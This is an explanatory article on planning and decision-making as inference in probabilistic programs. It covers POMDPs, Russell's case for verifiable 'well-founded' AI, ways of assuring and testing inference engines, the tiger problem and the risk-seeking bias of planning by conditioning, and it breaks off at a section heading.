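# Planning and decision-making as inference in probabilistic programs

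## Agents, probabilistic programs and what assurance means

Planning as inference is a method for choosing actions by treating the choice as a problem of inference from evidence. A programmer describes an uncertain situation as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over its possible runs. The program can include an agent, with its options, its beliefs and a measure of how good each outcome would be. An inference engine, a general-purpose algorithm that computes what a program implies given some evidence, then finds good actions for the agent or infers someone's probable goals from their actions.

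The method draws on statistics, artificial intelligence and the theory of programming languages. It interests people who work on AI safety because probabilistic programs have exact mathematical meanings, so researchers can prove properties of the engines that run them. It is less clear whether such proofs establish much once the system acts.

### Programs, evidence and engines

Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, start from a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel. Someone throws a fair die until a six comes up, and every throw happens to be even. How many throws should we expect there to have been? As a program the puzzle takes five lines:

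```
throws = 0
repeat
    die = random face from 1 to 6;  throws = throws + 1
    observe that die is even
until die is 6
```

The fourth line conditions the program by keeping only the runs that agree with the evidence. A run that ends on throw n with no odd number has probability (1/3)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/6. Over all n these add up to 1/4, and dividing by that total gives n a probability of (2/3)(1/3)ⁿ⁻¹ and a mean of 3/2. Most people answer three because they picture a die with only the faces 2, 4 and 6, but an odd throw rules out the whole run, and longer runs are more likely to contain one. In one online survey, only 27% of participants picked the right answer.

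Dividing by the total probability of the evidence, as in Bayes' rule, gives the posterior distribution. Evidence is usually noisier than "every throw was even", and conditioning on noisy evidence reweights runs instead of deleting them. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) uses the example of a pedestrian lost on a long road, between 0 and 3 km from home. The pedestrian walks random distances of up to 1 km, each in a random direction, until reaching home. A step counter then shows 1.1 km, with a typical error of 0.1 km, and the task is to infer where the walk started. The program weights each simulated walk by how well its length fits the reading. A walk of 0.9 km gets about 14% of the weight of a walk of exactly 1.1 km.

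Inference engines are either exact or approximate. Exact engines return a formula, but they accept only restricted programs, and the ones that Beutner and colleagues survey cannot handle the pedestrian, whose walk has no fixed maximum number of steps. The simplest approximate engine runs the program many times and keeps the runs that fit the evidence. It would keep one run in four on the die program but almost none with realistic evidence, so practitioners use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move randomly between possible runs and, over time, visit each in proportion to its probability. These methods scale better, but Zaiser and colleagues point out that they typically carry no strong guarantee about the error after any finite time.

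### Unknown objects

Many probability models assume a fixed list of objects. Belle (2017), in *Open-Universe Weighted Model Counting*, notes that this assumption fits badly with vision, language understanding and web mining, where a system has to infer from raw data which objects exist. An open-universe model instead represents uncertainty about which objects exist and which observations refer to the same object.

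Stuart Russell's lecture slides *Safe AI* (2023) sketch a probabilistic program for detecting fake accounts. The number of people is random, around a thousand give or take a factor of ten. Most people are honest and have one login each, while a dishonest person has perhaps a hundred. Logins with the same owner trade with each other far more often than logins with different owners do, and they nearly always recommend each other when they trade. Given the record of trades and recommendations, an inference engine can estimate how many people there are and which logins each one owns.

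*Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2012) gives a radar example written in BLOG, a language for open-universe models. Before any data arrive, the expected numbers are about four planes and one helicopter. Each aircraft may produce any number of blips, and some blips come from no aircraft. Helicopters often cause a characteristic flash in the signal. Six blips, one of them with a flash, could come from six aircraft or from two, and the program assigns a probability to each explanation. Larger models work the same way. According to *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), the new monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty began as a probabilistic program that took a few minutes to write, and in operation it may handle hundreds of thousands of random variables.

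### Adding an agent

So far nobody has had to do anything. The standard description of an agent that must act on noisy information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of states s, one of which is the true state at each moment;
- a set of actions a, and the probabilities P(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s';
- a set of observations o, and the probabilities P(o|s',a) of seeing o after action a has led to s';
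- a reward R(s,a), a number for how good it is to take action a in state s;
- a starting belief, and a rule for how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

The agent never sees the state. What it has is a belief state b, a probability distribution over the true state given everything it has done and seen. After each action and observation it computes a new one:

b'(s') ∝ P(o|s',a) Σₛ P(s'|s,a) b(s)

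The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor in front weights each state by how well it explains the observation, and the sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Suppose a pump is either sound or faulty. A sound pump develops a fault on one day in ten, and a faulty one stays faulty. Faulty pumps rattle on 80% of days and sound ones on 20%. The operator begins with a 20% belief in a fault, runs the pump for a day and hears a rattle. The predicted probability of a fault, before accounting for the rattle, is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Multiplying by the probability of a rattle gives 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224 for a faulty pump and 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144 for a sound one. After rescaling, the operator's belief in a fault is 61%.

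A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief state. Suppose a new pump costs 40 and another day with a faulty one costs 100. An operator who looks only one day ahead should then replace the pump whenever the belief in a fault exceeds 40%, as it does now. The general criterion is expected utility, which is a policy's total reward averaged over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Russell traces the idea from the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who proposed maximising expected value, through Daniel Bernoulli's notion of utility to the twentieth-century axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Most of AI adopted this criterion, with the designer supplying the utilities and the machine choosing actions to maximise their expected value.

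### Russell's case for "well-founded" AI

Russell worries that nobody can find the parts of a POMDP inside current AI systems. A large neural network is produced by an enormous number of small adjustments, and its designers cannot identify its beliefs or its objective. He argued in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, that impressive performance is therefore weak evidence of competence. His group had shown that an average human player could beat a Go program rated more than 1,000 points above the best human, by playing in an odd but legal style.

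His alternative is "well-founded" AI. In an interview published in *Community Perspective* by AI2050, a fellowship programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, he said this means that people can understand rigorously how a system works, what knowledge and goals it has, and what it will do. The testimony more technically describes a system built on logical or probabilistic representations that have a precise meaning and can be separated into well-defined components. Its designers derive the properties of the whole agent from the components and how they fit together. The slides add verified software underneath, and hardware that runs only programs with a certificate, which is output that lets a small trusted checker confirm a result without trusting whatever produced it.

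A POMDP written as a probabilistic program has a place for three of Russell's four items. Its probabilities and belief state represent what the system knows, its reward represents what the system wants, and its policy represents what the system will do. The policy fits less closely than the other two because someone or something has to compute it first.

Russell's case for probabilistic programming rests on the hypothesis that a general-purpose system needs to know things and reason with that knowledge. The inventors of the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, for example, relied on their knowledge of physics, not on studying billions of earlier observatories. Probability can handle partial and ambiguous knowledge, which logic alone handles poorly. *If We Succeed* argues that probabilistic languages can represent any probability model efficiently, and that their inference engines in principle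 spare the user from deriving a new algorithm for each problem. Russell also argues that such representations need not be made by hand, since science itself is a modular, well-defined body of knowledge that people learned from data.

In the same essay he thought it likely that within a decade the field would return to systems of this kind and use deep learning mainly for perception. That has not happened so far, and in late 2026 the most capable systems are still large neural networks. In his testimony, Russell also told the senators that formal verification overlaps only slightly with AI research, and that this overlap must grow considerably before any formal guarantee of safety is possible.

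Russell's own project has made a modest start. He became an AI2050 senior fellow in 2022, with a plan to combine expressive probabilistic languages, a rigorous theory of how to build agents from components, and formal verification. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) records that in October 2022 his research centre held a workshop where 51 people set out to write a research agenda for verifiable, well-founded systems. In August 2026 the project's page, AI2050's *Stuart Russell*, listed five papers, the newest from 2024. One of them, SMCP3, is directly about inference in probabilistic programs. It builds on sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of weighted guesses and updates them as evidence arrives. SMCP3 lets the programmer write the rule for proposing new guesses as a probabilistic program too. The other papers deal with look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network, program synthesis,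 coordination between agents and the theory of reinforcement learning. None of the listed work is a complete agent with proved properties, though the page may well leave things out. Russell also co-wrote a 2024 proposal called guaranteed safe AI, which the research organisation FAR.AI's page *Stuart Russell* describes as resting on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

### Assuring an inference engine

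Assurance is a checkable argument, backed by evidence or proof, that a system meets a stated requirement. An inference engine is required to return the conditioned distribution that the program defines. Several quite different kinds of work are described as assuring this, and an engine can have a strong result of one kind and still return a bad answer.

A formal semantics specifies what distribution a program defines. In the semantics that Beutner and colleagues use, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called a trace, fixes every random choice in advance. For the pedestrian, the trace 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 means that he starts 0.3 km from home, walks 0.2 km away, then 0.7 km back, and arrives after walking 0.9 km. With the trace fixed, the program returns one value with one weight. The probability that the answer lies in some range is the total weight of all traces that lead there, divided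 by the total weight of all traces, provided the divisor is neither zero nor infinite. A semantics like this is needed to define what it means for an inference engine to be correct, but it does not guarantee that any engine is.

Arora, Russell and colleagues prove the correctness of a form of Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that picks one uncertain variable and redraws it given the current values of the others. The ordinary version fails in open-universe models, where changing one variable can change which others exist. If the sampler changes an aircraft from a plane to a helicopter, for example, it needs a value for rotor length, which had none before. The new algorithm first reduces the current hypothesis to the variables that exist whatever value the chosen variable takes. For each candidate value, it then draws new values for any missing variables, and it selects one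 of the completed hypotheses with probability proportional to its weight. The proof establishes detailed balance, which means that under the correct distribution, the sampler moves from any one hypothesis to any other at the same rate as it moves back. Once the sampler's hypotheses follow the correct distribution, they therefore continue to follow it. If the sampler can also get from any possible hypothesis to any other, its long-run averages converge to the right answer.

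A proof that a sampler converges in the long run does not establish how long that takes. On the radar example, the new sampler took less than a second to settle on the probability that the flashing blip was a helicopter. BLOG's older engine was still far off after 30 seconds, because its attempts to change an aircraft's type always failed and it made progress only by inventing new aircraft and reassigning blips to them. Yet the older engine used the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which is designed to secure the same detailed balance. A user who stopped both at 30 seconds would have had a good answer from the new sampler and a bad one from the older engine, even though the same sort of theorem supports both. The theorem also covers only the procedure on paper, not the compiler that turns a BLOG model into running code.

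Guaranteed bounds apply directly to the answer from a finite computation. Zaiser and colleagues' simpler method can be worked by hand on the die program. After three throws, runs that have ended properly have a total probability of 13/54, and runs still going have 2/54; an odd number has eliminated the rest. Whatever the unfinished runs do, the total probability that survives conditioning lies between 13/54 and 15/54. Runs that end on the first throw account for 9/54, so the conditioned probability of a single throw lies between 9/15 and 9/13, or 0.60 and 0.69. The true value is 2/3, and each further throw cuts the probability of the unfinished runs to a third of its previous value. This method cannot bound the average number of throws, because it puts no limit on how long the unfinished runs might last. A second method can, by finding an exponentially decreasing curve that provably lies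 above the whole distribution, but not every program has such a curve. Both methods cover only discrete programs.

For programs with continuous random choices, Beutner and colleagues replace each random number in a trace with an interval and compute the smallest and largest weights the intervals allow. They applied their tool, GuBPI, to the pedestrian problem, on which two standard algorithms, one running in Anglican and the other in the widely used Pyro, returned clearly different answers. GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds, which ruled out Pyro's answer. Zaiser and colleagues later traced the error to an undocumented assumption in Pyro's code that every run makes the same number of random choices. The computation GuBPI needs grows exponentially with the number of random choices, so Beutner and colleagues recommend it mainly for testing inference engines on small programs.

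Software that computes guaranteed bounds can still return wrong ones. When Beutner's team compared GuBPI with an earlier tool that also computes bounds, the two sometimes returned ranges that did not overlap. For one query, the earlier tool gave 0.55 to 0.56 and GuBPI gave 0.0003 to 0.0004. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI. There was a mistake somewhere between the earlier tool's theory and its output, and nothing in the output showed it.

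Inference engines therefore need testing. In *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018) examined the repair histories of three engines, Edward, Pyro and Stan, and found 118 past bugs specific to probabilistic inference. Of these, 35 were errors in the algorithms or their accuracy, such as a missing term in a formula or a value counted twice. These are the worrying ones, because they produce plausible wrong numbers without a crash. They then built ProbFuzz, which generates small programs and data, runs them on several engines and compares the answers. In one case every data point y was seven times x, so the slope should have been near 7. Two of the three engines, and an older system called BUGS, gave that result, but Stan's answer averaged about 1. ProbFuzz found 67 new bugs, and by publication developers had accepted 51 fixes, some of them in the underlying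 libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow.

Comparing engines reveals an error only if the engines don't share it. Simulation-based calibration needs no second engine. It draws a hidden value from the program, simulates data from that value, and tests over many repetitions whether the engine's answers are systematically off. On the pedestrian example it ran for 32 hours without a clear result, but on a two-dimensional mixture model it took 1.5 hours, compared with four for GuBPI.

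### The program and the world

None of this work checks whether the program describes the world accurately. Both papers on bounds use "guaranteed" to refer to the mathematical meaning of the program as written. If the die is loaded, 3/2 is wrong for the die even though it is the correct answer for the five-line program. Similarly, an engine can compute 61% from the stated rates without error even if real pumps of that make rattle when nothing is wrong with them. Russell's testimony describes "formal oracles", systems that can reason only by provably sound steps and hence "cannot deceive or give incorrect answers". That holds only if the premises are true, because sound steps from a false model can lead to false conclusions.

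In practice the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. A surprising result might be a discovery, a bad model or a bug, and *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) observes that applied statisticians' checks on their models remain largely manual and informal. Sometimes people also change a model to fit the engine's limits. Beutner and colleagues found benchmark programs whose loops someone had cut off at a fixed depth so that an exact engine could process them. For one of these, the engine's answer was correct for the modified program but had a spike at 10, the cut-off, which the original program does not have.

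An agent inherits both problems, and it also has utilities, which observations in the model may never correct. Still, much of what an agent computes is ordinary inference. The belief update is conditioning, and the expected utility of a given policy is an average over runs, which an engine can estimate and sometimes bound. Planning adds the choice among policies. With two actions, two possible sensor readings and five days to plan for, the pump's operator faces 31 distinct situations and more than two billion policies. With ten days there are 1,023 situations, and the number of policies has 308 digits. Any practical planner examines a tiny share of them. Does the assurance people can give for an inference engine carry over when the engine chooses actions, or does planning add a search that nobody can check?

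## A complete agent in one program: the tiger problem

The FlipPy tutorial *Sequential Decision Making* builds an agent in about a page of code, small enough to check by hand, and then gives it a problem about a tiger behind a door. FlipPy is a library for writing probabilistic programs in ordinary Python. The tutorial takes its approach from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, with chapters dated 2016 to 2019. The book uses a similar language called WebPPL.

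### Choosing a restaurant by inference

The book starts with Tom, who wants pizza. The Italian restaurant serves it and the French one doesn't. A conventional program would look up the utility of each restaurant and return the better one. The book's program picks a restaurant at random, simulates the evening and keeps only the runs in which Tom eats pizza. Tom is at the Italian restaurant in all of those runs, so the engine returns "Italian" with probability 1. The die puzzle used the same operation to remove the odd throws, but here the condition is an outcome Tom hopes for, not one he has observed.

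Most choices have no single outcome to condition on. In the book's next version Tom cares about the quality of the meal. A bad meal has utility −10, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant produces these with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and the French one with 5%, 90% and 5%. That makes the expected utility 3.2 for the Italian and 5.3 for the French. In simplified form, the program is now:

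```
restaurant = random pick from Italian and French
u = average utility of a meal there
weight this run by exp(β × u)
return restaurant
```

The third line is a "factor" statement. It multiplies the weight of a run by the exponential of some number, where a hard condition would keep or delete the run. Italian and French runs start out equally likely. With β = 1 the factor statement multiplies their weights by about 25 and 200, so after rescaling Tom goes to the French restaurant with probability 89%. In general the program chooses action a in state s with probability

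P(a|s) ∝ exp(β × EU(s,a))

where EU is expected utility. This is softmax choice, and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 Tom tosses a coin. At β = 10 he goes to the Italian restaurant less than once in a billion evenings. The book's authors included the noise because they wanted to model people, who often choose something other than the best option. For an agent that should act optimally, they recommend a large β.

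The second line contains its own inference query. Before the engine can weight a run, it has to work out the distribution of meals at that restaurant and average over it. The program is therefore an example of nested inference, an inference query whose program itself runs inference queries. Weighting each run by the single meal it simulated would produce a different agent, one that favors gambles too much.

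### Looking ahead

When one choice follows another, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do next. Both the book and the tutorial handle this with functions that call each other. Stripped down, they look like this:

```
choose(state, steps):
    action = random pick from the available actions
    weight this run by exp(β × worth(state, action, steps))
    return action

worth(state, action, steps):
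    return the average, over simulated runs, of:
        next, reward = simulate(state, action)
        if the task is over or steps = 0:  reward
        otherwise:  reward + worth(next, choose(next, steps − 1), steps − 1)
```

To choose an action, the agent needs to know what each action is worth, which depends on what it will choose next. It predicts that choice by running `choose` again with one step fewer. The recursion stops when the task ends or the steps run out. The number of steps is called the horizon.

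In one of the book's examples, an agent starts at 0 on a line of integers and has four actions. With each action it can step left, step right or stay, and it receives a reward of 1 for each action it begins at position 3. It can earn a reward only if its first three actions are steps to the right, which put it at 3 for the fourth. An agent at 3 with one action left will receive a reward of 1. An agent at 2 with two actions left will therefore receive 1 if it steps right and nothing otherwise. Working backwards, the same reasoning applies at 1 and then at 0, so the agent's first action is a step right.

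When the agent predicts its own future actions, it accounts for the noise in its choices. If β is low, it expects to make mistakes later, so it assigns a lower value to any plan that a mistake would ruin.

### Turning beliefs into states

Unlike the agent on the line, which knows where it is, the agent in the tiger problem doesn't know which of two closed doors hides a tiger and which hides treasure. The tutorial takes this problem from a 1998 paper by Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues. The agent can open either door, which ends the game, or it can listen. When it listens, it hears a roar from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Every action carries a reward of −1. Finding the treasure adds 10 and finding the tiger adds −100, so opening a door yields a total of either 9 or −101.

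Since the agent never sees the tiger, the tutorial turns the POMDP into an ordinary decision problem whose states are beliefs. Opening a door at a given belief has an expected reward, and listening leads to one of two new beliefs, depending on where the roar comes from. The planning functions above then work unchanged. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the value of a belief b to an agent that always takes the best action:

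V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s,a) + γ Σₒ P(o|b,a) V(bₐ,ₒ) ]

The first sum is the expected immediate reward. The second averages the value of the new belief bₐ,ₒ over everything the agent might observe. The number γ sets the weight of later rewards, and it is 1 in the tiger problem.

Somebody still has to compute the new beliefs, and the tutorial does this with one more conditioned program:

```
update(belief, action, heard):
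    state = draw from belief
    next, sound = simulate(state, action)
    observe that sound = heard
    return next
```

The four lines update the agent's belief, as the belief formula did for the pump. Suppose the agent starts at even odds and hears a roar on the left. Runs with the tiger on the left and a roar on the left have total probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, and runs with the tiger on the right and a roar on the left have 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Conditioning removes all other runs, so the new belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.075) = 85%. The planner runs this update for each roar the agent hears and for every roar it might hear later.

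### When to stop listening

If the agent opens a door and p is its belief that the tiger is behind the other one, its expected reward is 9p − 101(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above about 92%. One roar raises the belief only to 85%, so the agent should listen again. A second roar from the same side raises it to 97%, while a roar from the opposite side returns it to 50%. The belief depends only on how many more roars have come from one side than from the other.

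The table compares opening the safer door with listening again, for an agent that can listen any number of times and takes the better option at each step.

| Lead | Belief about the tiger's side | Open the safer door | Listen again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −46 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 85% | −7.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 97% | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The agent should not open a door at 97% unless it has only one action left, even though the average reward would be positive. The third row can be checked by hand. With a lead of two, the next roar comes from the same side with probability 0.83, and the agent then opens a door, which is worth 8.4 on average. Otherwise it drops back to a lead of one, which is worth 5.2. Listening is therefore worth −1 + 0.83 × 8.4 + 0.17 × 5.2, or about 6.8. An agent that waits for a lead of three listens 4.2 times on average and meets the tiger in one game in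 183. An agent that opens at a lead of two listens 2.7 times and meets it in one game in 33, and its average total is 3.0 instead of 4.2.

The tutorial's demonstration uses a horizon of 5 and an inverse temperature of 1, which makes the agent noisier than the one in the table. At 97% confidence, the expected value is about 6.4 for listening and 5.7 for opening, so the agent listens about two-thirds of the time and otherwise opens the door. At 99.5%, it still wastes a point on listening about a quarter of the time. But it almost never opens a door at even odds, because opening is then about 50 points worse than listening and softmax choice gives it a tiny probability. The book describes the same pattern in a hiker who takes inefficient routes when little is at stake but is careful near a steep drop.

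The inverse temperature β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying β by ten.

### Changing the agent with one line

The agent's planning method is part of the program, so a modeller can change it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to model people who make plans and then abandon them. They wanted to infer what such people value from what they do.

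Their example is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, it values them at 3.2 and 3.4 and prefers to wait for the $110, but on day 30 it switches to the $100. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that exponential discounting, which shrinks value by the same proportion every day, is the only form that never produces such reversals.

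The modified program multiplies the utility by 1/(1 + k × delay), where `delay` counts how far ahead the agent is looking. Its functions also have to pass this counter along. When the agent imagines its next choice, the modeller can have the program pass on `delay + 1` or reset the counter to 0. With `delay + 1`, the agent assumes that its future self will weigh things as it does now. Evans and colleagues call this agent Naive. With 0, the agent correctly predicts that its future self will be impatient too, and they call this one Sophisticated.

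The two agents, Alice and Beth, have the same tastes and differ only in one argument in one function call. Both go out to eat. Alice, who is Naive, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth, who is Sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

In another of the tutorial's variations, an agent saves effort by planning with a simplified map. Before it plans a route across a grid scattered with rocks, it chooses which rocks to include on the map. The program includes each rock with probability one half, plans a route on that map and tests the route on the real grid. It then weights the run by the exponential of the route's value minus the number of rocks on the map. This weighting tends to keep rocks that would block a good route and drop irrelevant ones.

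An exact engine computes the behaviour of all these agents correctly. If a programmer mistakenly typed `delay + 1` instead of 0, the agent would end up in the donut shop, even though a proof about the engine would still hold.

### Programs and planning languages

Researchers in automated planning usually describe problems in special-purpose languages. PDDL, the best known, describes each action by its preconditions and effects. RDDL adds probabilities. In *Probabilistic Programs as an Action Description Language*, Brafman, Tolpin and Wertheim (2023) argue that probabilistic programs would be better, partly because programmers already know how to write them.

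One of their examples is a swarm of locusts in a nature reserve divided into nine cells, each with ten tons of plants. The swarm moves twice a night, guided by the smell of the plants in neighbouring cells, and eats half the plants in each cell it enters. The managers can spray one cell a night and have to guess where the swarm will rest the next day. In RDDL, a variable can take a value only once per time step, so the description needs another layer of variables for each nightly move. A program can use a loop for the moves, so adding a third means changing one number.

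In the other, more fundamental example, a robot is tidying a children's room and knows of three toys. Every minute it may find up to two more, with no limit on the total. PDDL and RDDL cannot express this because they require a fixed set of objects, whereas a program can add each new toy to a list. BLOG, the language of the radar example, could already express this. Brafman and colleagues credit it as a step towards their proposal but consider its data structures and inference methods too limited.

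They acknowledge that the more a language can express, the harder it is to reason about programs written in it, and that many questions about unrestricted programs are undecidable. But they argue that a planner doesn't have to analyse a program if it can run it. Many successful planners already work by simulation, and a probabilistic program is a simulator. Inference engines can also estimate useful quantities, such as the probability that a sailing boat following a given policy exceeds its cost limit.

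I find the case for describing problems this way much stronger than the case for solving them.

The paper gives tested RDDL code for the locusts but only pseudocode for the probabilistic program, and it does not report running a planner on either example. The first item on its research agenda is to develop planning algorithms for such programs.

### What a reader can check, and up to what size

The tiger agent's behaviour depends only on the two possible states, the 85% accuracy of listening, the three rewards, the horizon, the inverse temperature and the rule for updating beliefs. All of these are given here, so a reader can recompute any of the agent's decisions and compare the result with the program's.

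Such a check finds an error in the tutorial's code. When the agent listens with no steps left, the function that values actions returns 0 instead of −1 because it omits the penalty for listening. For an agent that starts at even odds and always takes the best action, the error shifts some values by up to 1 but never changes which action it chooses. The tutorial also uses this function to plan routes in grid worlds where lava squares carry a penalty of 10, and there the function omits that penalty on the last step of the look-ahead. The engine correctly computes the values that the program defines.

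Reading the program doesn't reveal whether the 85% is right. Suppose the doors muffle the sound and a listen is correct only 70% of the time. An agent that assumes 85% still opens a door at a lead of three, but it now needs 6.4 listens on average to reach that lead and opens the tiger's door in 7% of games. It calculates an average gain of 4.2 per game but loses 5.4.

Checking by hand also requires a small problem. On the line of integers, ten moves with three options each make 59,049 sequences, and the simple program works through them all, even though they end at only 21 different integers. The book's remedy is caching, which stores the result of each function call and reuses it when the call is repeated. With caching, the running time grows polynomially with the number of states and steps. FlipPy caches by default and keeps up to 1,024 results for each query.

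Caching works unusually well for the tiger problem. Twenty listens can produce over a million sequences of roars but only 21 different leads, so a planner that reuses results for equal beliefs has little to compute. In most POMDPs, different histories lead to different beliefs, so there is much less to reuse. With ten actions and ten possible observations, each step multiplies the number of histories by 100, which gives ten billion after five steps. Each belief can also be large. If a room holds thirty toys and each is either in place or not, an exact belief state has to cover more than a billion arrangements.

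A shorter horizon takes less computation, but it can change what the agent does. Suppose the tiger agent could also leave for a reward of zero. Looking two actions ahead, it would leave at once, because one listen can never justify opening a door. Looking three actions ahead, it would stay, because hearing two roars from the same side would make it profitable to open the other door. The book describes a related shortcut in which the agent plans as if it will stop learning after a few steps. This works well for some problems but fails in a search for a restaurant. A great restaurant and a bad one are side by side several blocks away, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It would find out by walking there, but it plans as if it won't, so it settles for somewhere closer.

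The other way to handle larger problems is to sample. FlipPy's introduction recommends exact enumeration for small discrete problems and sampling when there are too many states or the quantities are continuous. With sampling, the expected utility inside each factor statement becomes an estimate. The exponential can magnify the estimate's errors, and a reader can no longer recompute the expected utility by hand.

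## A gamble that shows why planning is not ordinary conditioning

An agent can choose a safe action that pays 1, or a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The gamble pays −4 on average, so the agent should play safe. This program looks like a reasonable way to find that out:

```
action = random pick from safe and gamble
reward = simulate(action)
weight this run by exp(reward)
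return action
```

A safe run gets a weight of e¹, about 2.7. A winning gamble gets about 148 and a losing one 0.007, so the average weight of a gamble is 0.1 × 148 + 0.9 × 0.007, or 14.8. After rescaling, the engine returns the gamble with probability 0.85. The program that chose Tom's restaurant averages the utilities before taking the exponential, which gives the gamble a weight of e⁻⁴, about 0.018, and a probability of 0.007.

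The engine is exact for both programs, but they compute different things. The program above infers which action a run probably contained, given that the run went well, and most of the weight belongs to gambles that happened to win. The restaurant program computes which action is better on average, which is what an agent needs to know before acting.

### Treating success as evidence

Researchers have treated decisions as inference from evidence since the 1980s. Cooper's *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (1988) argued that algorithms for belief networks, which represent only chance events, could also solve influence diagrams, which add decisions and utilities. *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams* later credited Cooper with starting this line of work. According to Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, the key step was to replace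 the utility with a random "success event" that is more probable when the utility is higher.

The method handles the gamble correctly if the probability of success rises linearly with utility. If a payoff of −5 never counts as success and a payoff of 5 always does, the safe action succeeds with probability 0.6 and the gamble with probability 0.1. The action most likely to succeed is also the one with the highest expected utility.

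Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, applied the idea to sequences of actions. The program treats the actions as hidden variables, and the engine infers them given that the agent reaches a goal within a set number of steps. Toussaint points out that this yields one fixed sequence of actions, which is not the same as a policy that maximises expected reward. Raiko and Tornio independently had the same idea and called it "optimistic inference control".

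Rewards that arrive at many different steps are harder to encode, because an agent's total reward is a sum, while inference algorithms work on products of many small factors. In 2006 Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey solved this by making the time of the success event random. The overall probability of success is then a sum of contributions from each step, like the expected total reward. Their algorithm alternates between running inference with the current policy and using the result to improve it. It finds optimal policies, but when the agent can see the true state it closely resembles policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm. Toussaint concedes that this makes it look like "a rather fancy, complicated new theory" for an old result, and expects the benefit in harder problems.

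*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) presents the version that is now best known. It gives every step its own success event, with probability exp(reward), and conditions on success at every step. The exponential turns the sum of rewards into a product, so standard algorithms apply. Since no probability can exceed 1, the modeller first subtracts a constant, here 5, to make all rewards zero or negative. A win then succeeds with certainty, a safe run with probability 1.8%, and a loss almost never. The gamble succeeds 10% of the time overall, so Bayes' rule gives the gamble a probability of 0.85, the same as in the four-line program.

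### Assuming good luck

When an agent plans by plain conditioning, two separate errors distort its choices in opposite directions. The gamble shows the error that comes from exponentiating the reward before averaging it. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, noted that direct use of Bayesian inference leads to risk-sensitive control, in which the agent's choices depend on the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

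A number λ, the risk parameter, controls how strongly. It gives an action the value

(1/λ) × log of the average of exp(λ × reward)

At λ = 1 the gamble is worth 2.70, compared with 1 for the safe action. At λ = 0.1 it is worth −3.41, and as λ approaches zero its value approaches the true average of −4. The agent chooses the gamble when λ is above about 0.57.

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula that explains what λ does. The agent may imagine outcomes with probabilities other than the true ones, but a penalty for the distortion is subtracted from its expected reward. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, divided by λ. At λ = 1 the agent does best by imagining that the gamble wins 99.96% of the time, which gives an expected reward of 5.00 minus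 a penalty of 2.30, or 2.70. At λ = 0.1 the penalty for the same distortion is ten times as large, and the agent imagines winning only 23% of the time. As λ approaches 0, the agent has to use the real odds.

Levine describes the same problem in terms of an agent that believes it has some control over the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to its actions. Such an agent would discount unlikely disasters, and Levine warns that the resulting policies can have "disastrously bad outcomes".

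### Treating one's own choices as chance

The other problem arises even when every action has a certain outcome. Suppose an agent first chooses between two branches and then picks one of ten actions. On the left branch, one action has a reward of 1 and the other nine have a reward of −5. On the right branch, all ten have a reward of 0.5. The agent should go left and take the action with a reward of 1.

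Marginal inference, the ordinary kind, computes the probability of the first choice by adding up the weights of all the runs that contain it. If the program picks actions uniformly at random, the left branch has an average weight of 0.1 × e¹ + 0.9 × e⁻⁵, or 0.28, and the right branch has e⁰·⁵, or 1.65. The engine therefore goes right with probability 0.86. This treats the agent's next choice as a roll of a ten-sided die. Planning instead assumes that the agent will choose the best action at that point, so it scores the left branch at e¹, or 2.72, and the right at 1.65.

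So marginal inference is too optimistic about chance outcomes and too pessimistic about the agent's later choices. No value of λ corrects both errors. Marginal inference prefers the left branch only when λ is above about 4.6, and at that setting it values the gamble at 4.5. The tiger agent avoids both errors because it averages over outcomes first and predicts its own later choices.

### Levine's repair

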